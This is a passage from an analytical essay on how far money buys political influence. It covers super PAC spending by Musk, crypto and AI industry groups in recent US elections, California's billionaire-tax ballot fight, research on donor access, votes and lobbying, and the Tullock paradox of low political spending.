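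A rough calculation suggests this money could have mattered. At the $365 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimated for television in presidential races, $200 million would buy about 550,000 votes. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by about 230,000 votes combined, and he would have lost without those three states. But the calculation probably overstates Musk's effect. It assumes that getting reluctant voters to the polls works as well as television, that a vote cost no more in 2024 than in the years up to 2018, and that enough of the money went to the right states. It also assumes that the other side, which had plenty of money, did not respond. Musk may have decided the election, but Trump's victory is very weak evidence that he did.

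In April 2025, Brad Schimel, the conservative Musk backed, lost a Wisconsin Supreme Court election that would decide whether liberals or conservatives held the majority. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, counted $54 million in spending by Schimel and his supporters and $46.2 million for the liberal, Susan Crawford, according to FOX6's *Wisconsin Supreme Court race spending tops $100M* (2025). Crawford won by 10 points, WisPolitics reported. A week before the vote, two super PACs tied to Musk had spent $17.7 million, nearly a fifth of all spending to that point, according to IVN's *Super PAC Spending Tops $49 Million in Most Expensive State Judicial Election* (2025). Sandler, writing for Wisconsin Watch, gives a higher total than the Brennan Center's, $114.2 million, which excludes another $30.3 million that Musk gave away to voters.

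Voters usually know little about judicial candidates, which could make a court race a good target for a rich spender. In this race, however, control of the court mattered to both parties, and other billionaires, including George Soros, gave to Crawford's side. Musk's money made the race more expensive without giving Schimel much of a lead in spending. Total spending was roughly double the previous record for an American court race, set in Wisconsin two years earlier (Bauer 2025).

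In 2026 Musk gave more than any donor ever had in one election cycle, over $445 million by mid-October. Cameron (2026), in *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence*, reports that $216 million went to America PAC and $168 million to the main Republican super PAC for Senate races. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. More than $200 million of Musk's money went to Texas. Cameron says it supported the Republican candidates for the Senate and for governor, while Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, says all of it went to the Senate race. Republicans lost both Texas races, though Trump had carried the state by double digits two years before.

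The money may have helped despite these losses. Donors who care about control of the Senate give most where their side is in danger, and the Republicans might have lost Texas by more without Musk's money. But the largest donations on record were not enough to hold two seats in a Republican-leaning state during a bad year for the party.

### Win rates and single-issue super PACs

A super PAC that cares about only one issue can support candidates from both parties. Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry funds, has done this since the 2024 elections. That year it took credit for defeating Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and cited a 91% win rate. Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026, even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

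A Fairshake spokesman said after the 2026 elections that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White, whose totals differ slightly, grouped the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million that White counts for Fairshake went to candidates who lost.

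A super PAC could achieve nearly the same win rate with money that had no effect at all. Suppose that each of the 74 favourites had a 98% chance of winning without Fairshake's help, and each of the other 18 had a 50% chance. The expected number of wins is then

74 × 0.98 + 18 × 0.5 ≈ 81.5

which is 89% of the 92 races. Fairshake won 84, or 91%. Ten wins out of 18 is also about what coin tosses would produce. Eighteen races are too few to rule out a useful effect, however. If the money had raised each candidate's chance from 50% to 60%, the expected number would be about 11.

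Backing safe candidates may still have made sense for Fairshake, since it was rewarding politicians who would be in Congress anyway. Fairshake did better in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. White counts $48.5 million of crypto spending in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. But the industry spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton in Illinois's Democratic Senate primary, and she won both the primary and the seat.

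The AI industry has two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle.

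The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second despite the heavier spending on his side, but Leading the Future did not get much of what it wanted either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

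After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found that, as of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future's affiliates did spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Opponents can use a donation against a candidate when voters dislike the donor.

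### Threats that work without winning

A super PAC doesn't need to win many elections if legislators change their behaviour to avoid an attack. Suppose a legislator values keeping his seat at W, and that voting against an industry brings an attack with probability q. If an attack would lower his chance of re-election by d, he has a reason to give in when

q × d × W > v

where v is what it would cost him to vote the industry's way, in lost principle or lost support. Take a legislator whose chance of re-election is 90%, or 80% if a super PAC attacks him. The super PAC would lose four of every five such fights. But an attack would still double his risk of losing his job, and he may prefer to give way on a technical bill that few of his voters follow.

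A super PAC can also threaten many legislators at once. With $100 million, it could pay for only five attacks of $20 million each, but a hundred legislators might fear being one of the five targets. It does not have to spend money attacking those who comply out of fear, so its reported spending may understate its influence.

Sledge describes Fairshake's model as building a huge war chest and using it to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. White thinks that much of crypto's leverage in Congress came from legislators' fear of its dominance, and that the 2026 losses have greatly weakened it. Both accounts are plausible, but neither measures how many votes in Congress the fear changed. The inequality suggests that White is right that the losses reduced crypto's leverage, since a visible failure lowers every legislator's estimate of d. It also suggests that threats work best on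 obscure questions, where v is small, and AI was no longer obscure by the autumn of 2026.

### Ballot measures and the advantage of the status quo

In a ballot measure, citizens vote directly on a law, with no party labels to guide them. Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups, which have money but few volunteers, rarely pass new laws this way and are much better at blocking them. Supporters have to convince a majority that a measure is a good idea, while opponents only have to raise doubts, because uncertain voters can keep things as they are by voting no.

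De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011) disputed the size of this advantage in *Financing Direct Democracy*, a study of California propositions from 1976 to 2004. They argued that supporters spend more when their measure is at risk of failing, which makes their money look ineffective. After correcting for this, they found that spending in favour of an initiative substantially raised its chance of passing, just as spending against it lowered that chance.

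Defenders of the status quo also have an advantage in legislatures, because a bill must usually pass several stages. A bill with an 80% chance of passing each of four stages would become law about 41% of the time. An opponent who halves its chance at one stage cuts that to about 20%, while a supporter who guarantees its passage at one stage raises it only to about 51%.

California's Proposition 40 was an unusually large test of whether money can block a law. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mainly to replace federal health funding. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, according to a count by the news organisation CalMatters reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Supporters raised $33.5 million, according to *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more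 than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026). Voters rejected the measure in November 2026 by 52.8% to 47.2%.

For the billionaires as a group, the spending made sense even if it had only a tiny effect. The union behind the measure expected the tax to raise $100 billion. Spending S to avoid a loss of V pays if it raises the chance of avoiding the loss by more than

S / V = $378 million / $100 billion ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4 percentage points. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a nonpartisan adviser, estimated only "tens of billions" in revenue. If the true figure was $30 billion, the required increase was about 1.3 points.

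In a close contest, moving very few votes can raise the chance of defeat by 0.4 points. If forecasters had expected a tie, with a typical error of 4 points in the vote share, moving one voter in 2,500 would have been enough. Spending could also make financial sense for a single donor. Someone worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion, so a gift of $102 million, the amount that the Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave, would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of defeat by about 1 point. Because the required effect is so small, we can infer little from the billionaires' willingness to pay about how much their money achieved.

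The defeat has other possible explanations. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the tax from early on, as did Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, which worried about how the state would divide the revenue and about rich taxpayers leaving, according to ABC News's *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Californians also have a long record of rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot box, as Walters notes in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (2026). Yet the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026), so a general dislike of taxing the rich can't be the whole explanation. Some voters may have accepted Newsom's argument against a wealth tax in a single state, or the campaign may have persuaded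 them. A 10-to-1 advantage in money could plausibly have moved the 2.8% of voters who decided the result, but this vote alone cannot prove that it did.

The $378 million also paid for two measures that billionaires had put on the ballot to cancel the tax. Even if Proposition 40 had passed, either rival measure would have voided it by winning more votes (Wallace, 2026, *Sergey Brin's $102 million helped sink California's billionaire tax*). Proposition 41 failed. Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on personal property, including shares and business holdings. On 13 November, with about 96% of votes counted, it led by 2.6 points and the Associated Press said it was set to pass (Political Wire, 2026, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*).

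Proposition 42 shows that money can also help pass a measure, though again with Newsom's support. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that billionaires supplied $159 million for it and that its supporters advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. It is unusual for a new law because it preserves the existing situation. As a constitutional amendment, it may last much longer than a victory in one election. The union behind Proposition 40 has promised to try again in 2028, but it will now have to overcome the ban as well.

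On the same day, the technology industry lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI, according to Stan. Most of these measures proposed new restrictions on construction, so the industry was defending the status quo and should have had the advantage. The difference is probably that residents had their own reasons to object, such as electricity bills and water use, and did not have to imagine how a data centre would affect their town. Advertising can more easily make people doubt a complicated tax than change their minds about a building next door.

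### Owning the news

A rich person can also buy or found a news organisation, which reaches people every day and does not look like a campaign. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu estimated how much Fox News, the conservative American channel, changes votes. They used differences in Fox's channel number across local cable systems, because conservatives choose to watch Fox and simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would not show whether it had changed their votes. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and Fox's number in a given place had little to do with residents' politics.

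Where a better channel position led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican share of the vote rose by about 0.3 percentage points. A presidential candidate would need to air about 1,700 more advertisements than their opponent to gain as much, based on estimates by Sides and colleagues. Martin and Yurukoglu then modeled how viewers choose channels and how what they watch changes their opinions. The model implied that without Fox News the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008.

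The last two numbers are far larger than any estimate for advertising, and large enough to decide most modern presidential elections, but they are much less certain than the first result. The first result is based on channel numbers, which can be used to measure what happens when people watch slightly more or less. The last two are based on a model of what would happen if the whole channel disappeared and its viewers found something else to watch. A persistent effect is still plausible, because viewers who like a channel come back to it every day, whereas the influence of an advertisement fades within weeks.

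A successful news channel earns money, so its owner may not have to pay for the political influence it brings. But the owner has to keep the audience, which limits how far the channel can depart from what viewers want to hear. Krcmaric and colleagues give the example of Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's largest private television station, used it to raise his profile and became prime minister. Musk owns the social network X and posted there constantly for Republican candidates in 2026. He had also made the largest donations in American history, but his candidates in Texas lost.

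## Do donations and lobbying change what governments do?

Someone who wants a favour from a government can give money to the likely winner of an election and hire lobbyists to press his case, without needing to change who wins. There is good evidence from the United States that donations buy meetings, and much weaker evidence that they change votes on major bills. Donors seem to have more influence over amendments, enforcement and other decisions that few people follow. In Brazil and Colombia, donors also receive public contracts.

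### Meetings with congressional offices

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the US House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, turned these requests into a randomised experiment. All 191 representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet formally signed on as a cosponsor of the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend. The researchers sorted the offices into 64 small groups of similar legislators. One randomly chosen office in each group received an email describing the visitors as local campaign donors. The other 127 offices received the same email, except that it called them local constituents.

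The table shows how often offices offered a meeting with someone of at least a given rank. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if mentioning donations had made no difference.

| Rank of the person offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
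| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or higher | 30.7% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting at all, and that gap could easily be chance. But they met with a member of Congress or a chief of staff, the most senior aide, about five times as often as constituents did, in 8 of 64 offices compared with 3 of 127. The effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain because these counts are small.

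The email did not mention how much the visitors had given, or to whom. A donor who has handed the legislator a large cheque in person would presumably get better access. Kalla and Broockman could not tell why offices responded as they did. Staff may have hoped for a donation, wanted to keep the visitors from funding an opponent, or assumed that donors know and care more about policy. All the visitors lived in the district, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rich outsider would get a meeting ahead of a local voter.

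The study also does not show whether the meetings changed anything. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in both groups, and the House never voted on it.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, ran a field experiment with freedom of information requests to local governments in five states. They found no evidence that donors had greater access. This result may differ from the one for meetings with congressmen because officials have a legal duty to answer information requests, while a meeting is a favour.

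Access probably matters most to people who have a specific request and a professional to make it. Weschle cites a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that politicians who had received donations from a company or its employees were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to work on bills the company had lobbied on. This suggests that companies use donations to get their lobbyists a hearing.

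### Votes on bills

For decades, researchers looked for the influence of money mainly in roll-call votes, which record how each legislator voted. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) collected 36 studies that related these votes to donations from PACs. In about three-quarters of the estimates, donations either had no statistically significant effect or appeared to make legislators less likely to vote as the donor wanted.

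The remaining quarter is far more than chance would produce. If donations never had any effect, only about one estimate in 40 would significantly favour donors by the usual statistical standard. A single study may also be too small to detect a modest effect, and pooling studies can help. Thomas Stratmann's 2005 meta-analysis pooled these same studies and, as Weschle reports, rejected the hypothesis that donations have no effect on votes.

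However, pooling studies cannot remove a bias that they share. Donors often give to legislators who already agree with them, which produces a correlation between money and votes even if the money changes nothing. They may also give to undecided legislators, which would hide a real effect, because these legislators vote with the donor less often than firm allies do.

Ansolabehere and colleagues tried to get around this by following House members from 1978 to 1994. They measured votes using scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which show how often a member took its side on selected bills. Their most convincing model compared each member's scores over time, much as Levitt compared repeat challengers, so a member's usual views could not bias the result.

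In a model that compared different members, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score about 2 points higher, and an extra $50,000 from labour union PACs with a score about 6 points lower. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points. In a model that compared each member's own scores over time, both effects of money fell below one point and were no longer distinguishable from zero.

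The score covers 12 to 20 bills in each two-year Congress that matter to business in general, so it would miss a dairy company's influence on a dairy bill. Some earlier studies of narrow economic questions found more evidence of influence. By the survey's count, Stratmann's two papers on farm bills found significant effects in 21 of 30 estimates, while Janet Grenzke's study of 30 votes on varied subjects found them in 6 of 100. The studies used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

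A group that buys votes should buy only as many as it needs, so it has no reason to pay for support on a bill that will pass by a hundred votes. If vote buying happens, an unusual number of bills should therefore pass narrowly, and donations should cluster around them. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* reports such a link between narrowly passed House bills and well-timed donations over two decades. Narrow wins alone would be weak evidence, since party leaders also count votes and hold back bills they expect to lose, but the timing of the donations is harder to explain that way.

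### Amendments and enforcement

Recorded votes may be the wrong place to look for influence. A vote on a whole bill is public, and donors and legislators both have reason to hide a favour. Weschle notes that adding or deleting a sentence in committee could be worth a great deal to one company without anyone else noticing. A donor might also want to keep a proposal off the agenda, which would leave no vote to study.

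McKay (2019), in *Buying Amendments?*, argued that donations are most likely to work when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting negative attention. She tested this on the health reform that became the Affordable Care Act. In 2009, nearly 900 interest groups wrote to the Senate Finance Committee about what they wanted in the bill. Groups that gave more money were more likely to get what they asked for, and this relationship was especially strong for amendments that senators offered in committee.

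McKay compared the requests of 866 groups with 564 amendments, partly with plagiarism-detection software, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018) reports similar and even identical wording in the groups' letters and the amendments. In *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, McKay found that lobbyists who hosted fundraising events for committee members were four times more likely than other lobbyists to have their requests introduced as amendments.

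Identical wording is good evidence that senators copied from lobbyists, but weaker evidence that they did so for money, because lobbyists are likely to raise funds for senators who already agree with them. Senators may also introduce an amendment to please a supporter, knowing that the committee will reject it.

Money may also affect how officials apply a law after it passes. Weschle describes a 2005 study by Gordon and Hafer, which found that nuclear power firms that made donations faced less monitoring. Brogaard and colleagues (2021) found that companies that gave to local politicians were more likely to renegotiate their government contracts later, which let them bid lower to win those contracts. Results conflict on protection from imports. Drope and Hansen (2004) found that donations led to favourable decisions, while an earlier study by Hansen and Park, which Ansolabehere and colleagues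 cite, found that an industry's total PAC donations typically made no difference to its chances of getting protection.

### Votes after natural disasters

If publicity restrains legislators, they should side with donors more when voters are distracted. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2025), in *Pandering in the Shadows*, tested this with natural disasters, which fill the news at times unrelated to the business of Congress. An earlier version, *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (2018), covers 1,525 House bills and 200 American disasters between 2005 and 2017.

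For every vote, the study compared how much money the member of Congress had received from interest groups on each side. Patrick McHenry, a Republican from North Carolina, had received $254,050 from supporters of a bill to weaken consumer protection in car lending and $1,000 from its opponents. He voted for the bill, so the study counted this as a vote with his donors.

Kaplan and colleagues' *Under the cover of disaster* (American Economic Association, 2025) found that members of Congress sided with their donors about 80% of the time in the three days before a disaster and about 86% in the three days from its start. The share then returned to normal. Television news covered politics less during the same three days from the disaster's start. Members whose own voters were not affected also sided with donors more often, and the paper found no sign that Congress took up different kinds of bills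 after disasters.

Six percentage points in a House of 435 members is about 26 votes, enough to decide many bills. The effect on results is probably smaller, because members whose donors support a bill and members whose donors oppose it shift their votes in opposite directions.

This natural experiment varies public attention while the amount of money stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues say they cannot identify the effect of the donations themselves. Some legislators may privately agree with their donors and feel free to vote that way only when few people are watching. The result does show that scrutiny limits what donors get, whether or not their donations secured it.

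### State policy after Citizens United

Researchers have also used the Citizens United ruling to test whether corporate spending changes state policy. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) compared each state that had to lift its ban on corporate political spending with a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average tracked the state's policy before the ruling, and treated any later difference as the ruling's effect.

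They estimated that the ruling lowered the top rate of state corporate income tax by about 4%, so that a 7% rate would become roughly 6.7%. The reduction was about 8% in states that had banned spending by corporations but not by unions. The affected states also changed their rules on civil lawsuits in ways that favoured companies. There were no clear changes in laws on abortion, guns or the government's power to take private property, where most companies have little at stake. If the ruling had worked only by electing more Republicans, abortion and gun laws should also have changed. However, the abortion estimate is imprecise and points in a conservative direction.

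Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, instead used a simpler before-and-after comparison of the two groups of states and found no significant effect on tax rates, tax revenue or special tax breaks for individual firms. For most rates, however, they could rule out only changes larger than 10% to 20%, so they could easily have missed a 4% cut. The published 2023 version therefore allows for a moderate effect on corporate tax. Both studies are consistent with a small cut, and neither supports the fear that companies would drastically change state taxes once they could spend freely.

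The result for special tax breaks is harder to reconcile with the view that money works best on narrow favours, because a tax break for one factory benefits a single company and few voters follow it closely. Slattery and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that the bans may never have limited corporate influence much. A company that wanted a tax break could still lobby for it, and in many states it could donate.

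### What investors think donations are worth

If donations bought valuable favours, a company's shares should rise when a candidate it funded wins. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch describe how they tested this with nearly 19,000 elections and almost 3,000 firms. Shares in firms whose candidate barely won performed almost identically to shares in firms whose candidate barely lost. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.3% of a firm's value from one race.

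Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports that firms that backed a winning candidate gained an average of 0.05% in value, which could easily be chance. For the median firm, worth about $1 billion, that gain would be about $500,000, with an upper limit of about $3 million. Both amounts are far more than the $3,750 that the median firm gave in an election cycle, but neither suggests that a firm can buy a major policy change by backing a winner.

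Studying only close races leaves out some of the most useful legislators, such as committee chairs with safe seats. Fowler and his colleagues therefore also looked at how share prices moved as betting odds changed during 119 Senate races, and again found nothing significant. A harder problem is that a donor may benefit even if its candidate loses. If the winner forgives firms that backed the loser, or if donors get a hearing even from politicians they have never funded, firms on both sides will do equally well and comparing them will show no gain.

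*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* avoids this problem by studying legal decisions that changed how much companies could give to anyone. The decisions affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate donations but had no apparent effect on the share prices of the firms concerned. Investors may have expected companies to find other ways to influence politics. *Disguised Contributions to Political Campaigns*, by Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, found that firms that reached the legal limit on donations spent an extra $549,000 on lobbying per election cycle, more than 100 times the limit.

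Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, reached a very different estimate. In close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, firms that had backed the winner gained 1.7% to 6.8% of their share value relative to firms that had backed the loser. The market's reaction may be easier to see because special elections take place on their own, but they are rare, so a few unusual cases could produce a large average. The study of 19,000 elections is probably the better guide for a typical donation.

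### Public contracts in Brazil and Colombia

Donors have received more obvious rewards in some other countries. In a 2014 study cited by Weschle, Boas and colleagues found that Brazilian firms that gave to winning candidates from the governing party received contracts worth many times their donations. Other researchers found that Brazilian firms that backed winners got bank loans more easily, and that people who donated to the party in power were 50% more likely to get a public sector job afterwards.

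Gulzar and colleagues (2022) compared donors to winning mayoral candidates in Colombia with donors to the runners-up. The winners' donors received more municipal contracts, especially where the legal limits on donations were looser. According to another study in Weschle's review, Colombian mayors who relied on donors also enforced environmental rules less, which led to more deforestation.

These results fit McKay's conditions well. A mayor who controls contracts can deliver a private benefit alone, while a member of Congress who wants to change a law needs the support of hundreds of colleagues. Donors' motives may differ too. Rueda and Ruiz found that many Colombian donors seek influence and that, apart from candidates' relatives, very few give simply to express support. In the United States, most individual donors say they give because they agree with the candidate.

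Banning corporate donations can remove donor firms' advantage in winning public contracts, as happened in Lithuania. The change after the ban is better evidence that donations affected contracts than a correlation between the two would be. Well-run firms might both donate more and win more contracts, but a ban on donations would not make them worse at the work.

### Lobbying

The effects of lobbying are hard to measure because lobbyists choose which issues to work on. The largest study of who wins, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington and drew on interviews with people on the competing sides. Differences in money and other resources rarely predicted which side would win. Defenders of existing policy usually won, and on most issues policy had not changed after two years.

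Baumgartner and his colleagues gave two reasons why money predicted so little. Coalitions often mix rich and poor members, so a large company may find other large companies on the opposing side. And existing policy already reflects earlier contests, which the rich may have won. The second reason limits the study's conclusions, because if wealthy groups shaped a law twenty years ago and now only have to defend it, their past success looks like an advantage of the status quo rather than an effect of money.

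Clients pay heavily for connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, examines lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year, and stayed lower. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the relationship. This does not prove that the relationship got clients better decisions, although those who spend this much year after year probably have some reason to think it does.

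Lobbying can also affect policy without changing anyone's mind. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft text and information about how others will vote. Legislators have time for only a few of the causes they support, and free help may lead them to work on the lobbyist's cause instead of another one. A bill that would otherwise have died in committee might then move forward, but studies of roll-call votes would miss this effect because the legislators' votes would stay the same.

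### Whose preferences does policy follow?

A broader approach is to ask whether governments do what rich people want, whatever the means of influence. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. For every proposal they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, and they scored the positions of major interest groups. Their main model was roughly

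adoption = a + 0.03M + 0.76R + 0.56G

where M is the support of middle-income people, R is the support of the affluent and G is the balance of interest groups. When they considered middle-income people alone, policy seemed to follow their wishes fairly well. Once the model included the other two, their influence almost vanished. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, and many news reports said that they had shown America to be an oligarchy.

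Omar Bashir replied in 2015 that the method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. The views of the two income groups were highly correlated (about 0.78), so the model had to separate their effects using the minority of cases where they differed. Survey estimates of preferences also contain errors, and when two measures are so similar, small errors can lead a model to attribute shared influence to only one group. Bashir also pointed out that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in whether proposals succeeded.

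In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien examined how often middle-income and affluent people got their way when they disagreed. Majorities of both groups wanted the same thing on about 90% of the proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. With so few cases, that gap could easily be due to chance.

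The 53% figure also has a weakness, because a simple count of wins does not separate influence from the advantage of the status quo. Most proposals fail, so whichever group opposes a change usually wins. Gilens and Page's model handles this better because it estimates whether support makes a change more likely. But it is not enough to show that ordinary people have no influence, and the critics are right that the two groups seldom want opposite things.

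Neither side measured how much political influence a fortune can buy. People at the 90th percentile are mostly well-paid professionals, and surveys include too few billionaires to estimate their views. Policy could also follow affluent people's preferences even if they spent nothing on politics, because they vote more and most politicians are affluent themselves.

### Narrow, obscure and unopposed decisions

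A simple inequality helps explain why money seems to work in some of these studies and not in others. Suppose that an official doesn't care about the merits of a request. Granting it brings him support worth g from the donor, and refusing it brings him support worth r from the donor's opponents. Voters will notice with probability s, and if they do, he loses L. He has a reason to grant the request when

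g − r > s × L

A natural disaster lowers s for a few days, which helps donors. An amendment to one clause of a long health bill always has a low s. L is small when a favour costs each voter very little, as with the American sugar subsidy. If nobody else has a stake, r is zero. On abortion or a general tax rise, s, L and r are all large, and a donor would need an enormous g to make a difference.

In an invented example, an official values a company's support at 10 and would lose 100 if voters became angry over a favour. If voters have a 5% chance of noticing, his expected loss is 5 and he grants it. If a newspaper story raises the chance to 50%, his expected loss is 50, and the company would have to offer five times as much. With the chance at 5%, a rival company could also stop the favour by offering 6 for a refusal, because the 6 he would give up and the expected loss of 5 add up to more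 than 10. This would work even if no voter ever heard about the favour.

The inequality does not account for whether the official has the power to do what the donor wants. One senator can introduce an amendment and one mayor can award a contract, but a donor who wants a new national law has to satisfy the inequality for a majority of legislators, each with different voters and opponents. A rich person could therefore win many narrow favours and become much richer without being able to set policy on any question the public follows.

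## Why is so little spent on politics if favours are worth so much?

If donors can win narrow favours cheaply, more donors should want them, and competition should push up the price. In 1972 the American economist Gordon Tullock asked why this had not happened. Campaign spending was then about $200 million. Ansolabehere and colleagues point out that a reasonable return on that sum would have been worth $300 million at most, while federal spending and regulation were supposedly worth hundreds of billions. Economists call this gap between political spending and the apparent value of favours the Tullock paradox.

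Campaign spending is still tiny compared with federal spending. Candidates, parties and groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. In the 2026 midterms, political advertising alone passed $12 billion (Greenwood, *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, 2026), and the federal government now spends about $7 trillion a year. The two campaign totals don't cover the same things, but both come to less than 0.2% of one year's federal spending. The record $646 million that corporations put into federal politics in the 2026 elections (Public Citizen, *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026) is less than 0.01% of one year's federal spending.

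Ansolabehere and colleagues also compared each industry's donations in 2000 with the value of the policy it cared about. The last column divides the policy's value by the donations.

| Industry | Donations | Policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement | about 10,000 |
| Crop producers | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | about 6,700 |
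| Dairy | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | about 770 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in subsidies to all energy firms | about 50 |

These ratios exaggerate what donors gain. A defence contractor has to build the aircraft, and the government would buy aircraft even if no contractor donated. The ratios also leave out lobbying, on which interest groups spent about ten times as much as on PAC contributions in 1997 and 1998. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) also lists charitable giving, political connections and "dark money" from undisclosed donors as ways companies seek influence. If contractors keep a tenth of their revenue as profit and spend ten times as much on lobbying as on donations, the ratio for defence falls from 10,000 to about 90, which is still far better than most investments.

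### What a contest should cost

Tullock's work on rent-seeking makes the puzzle more precise. A rent is income that a government favour creates beyond what a competitive market would pay, and rent-seeking is spending resources to obtain it. In a 1980 paper, Tullock treated rent-seeking as a contest in which each rival's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. If a rival spends x, everyone together spends T, and the prize is worth V, his expected profit is

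V × x/T − x

He should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to his expected winnings, which happens when V(T − x)/T² = 1. With n equal rivals, T is nx, and solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V / n²

Two rivals for a favour worth $1 billion would therefore spend $250 million each, or $500 million in total. Ten rivals would spend $90 million each, or $900 million in total. The industries in the table spend a far smaller share of what their favours are worth.

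Francesco Parisi argues in Cato Unbound's *The Political Advocacy Paradox* that the contest model can itself produce low spending. If spending has increasing returns, the rivals' total spending can exceed the value of the prize, so they lose money on average. Sensible rivals then sometimes stay out, and occasionally all of them do, leaving a valuable favour unclaimed. But with two equal rivals, this requires returns to increase so steeply that doubling one's spending more than quadruples one's odds of winning. The estimates of lobbying's effects described below suggest diminishing returns instead.

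Unequal stakes between rivals are a more plausible reason for low spending. Suppose an industry stands to gain $1 billion from a favour, and the only organised opponent stands to lose $10 million. In the same model, the industry spends about $9.8 million, the opponent spends about $98,000, and the industry wins 99% of the time. The industry gets back about $100 for each dollar it spends, though its last dollar only breaks even. It can spend so little because it faces little opposition. If the opponent were instead an industry with $1 billion to lose, total spending would rise from about $10 million to $500 million.

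### The sugar vote

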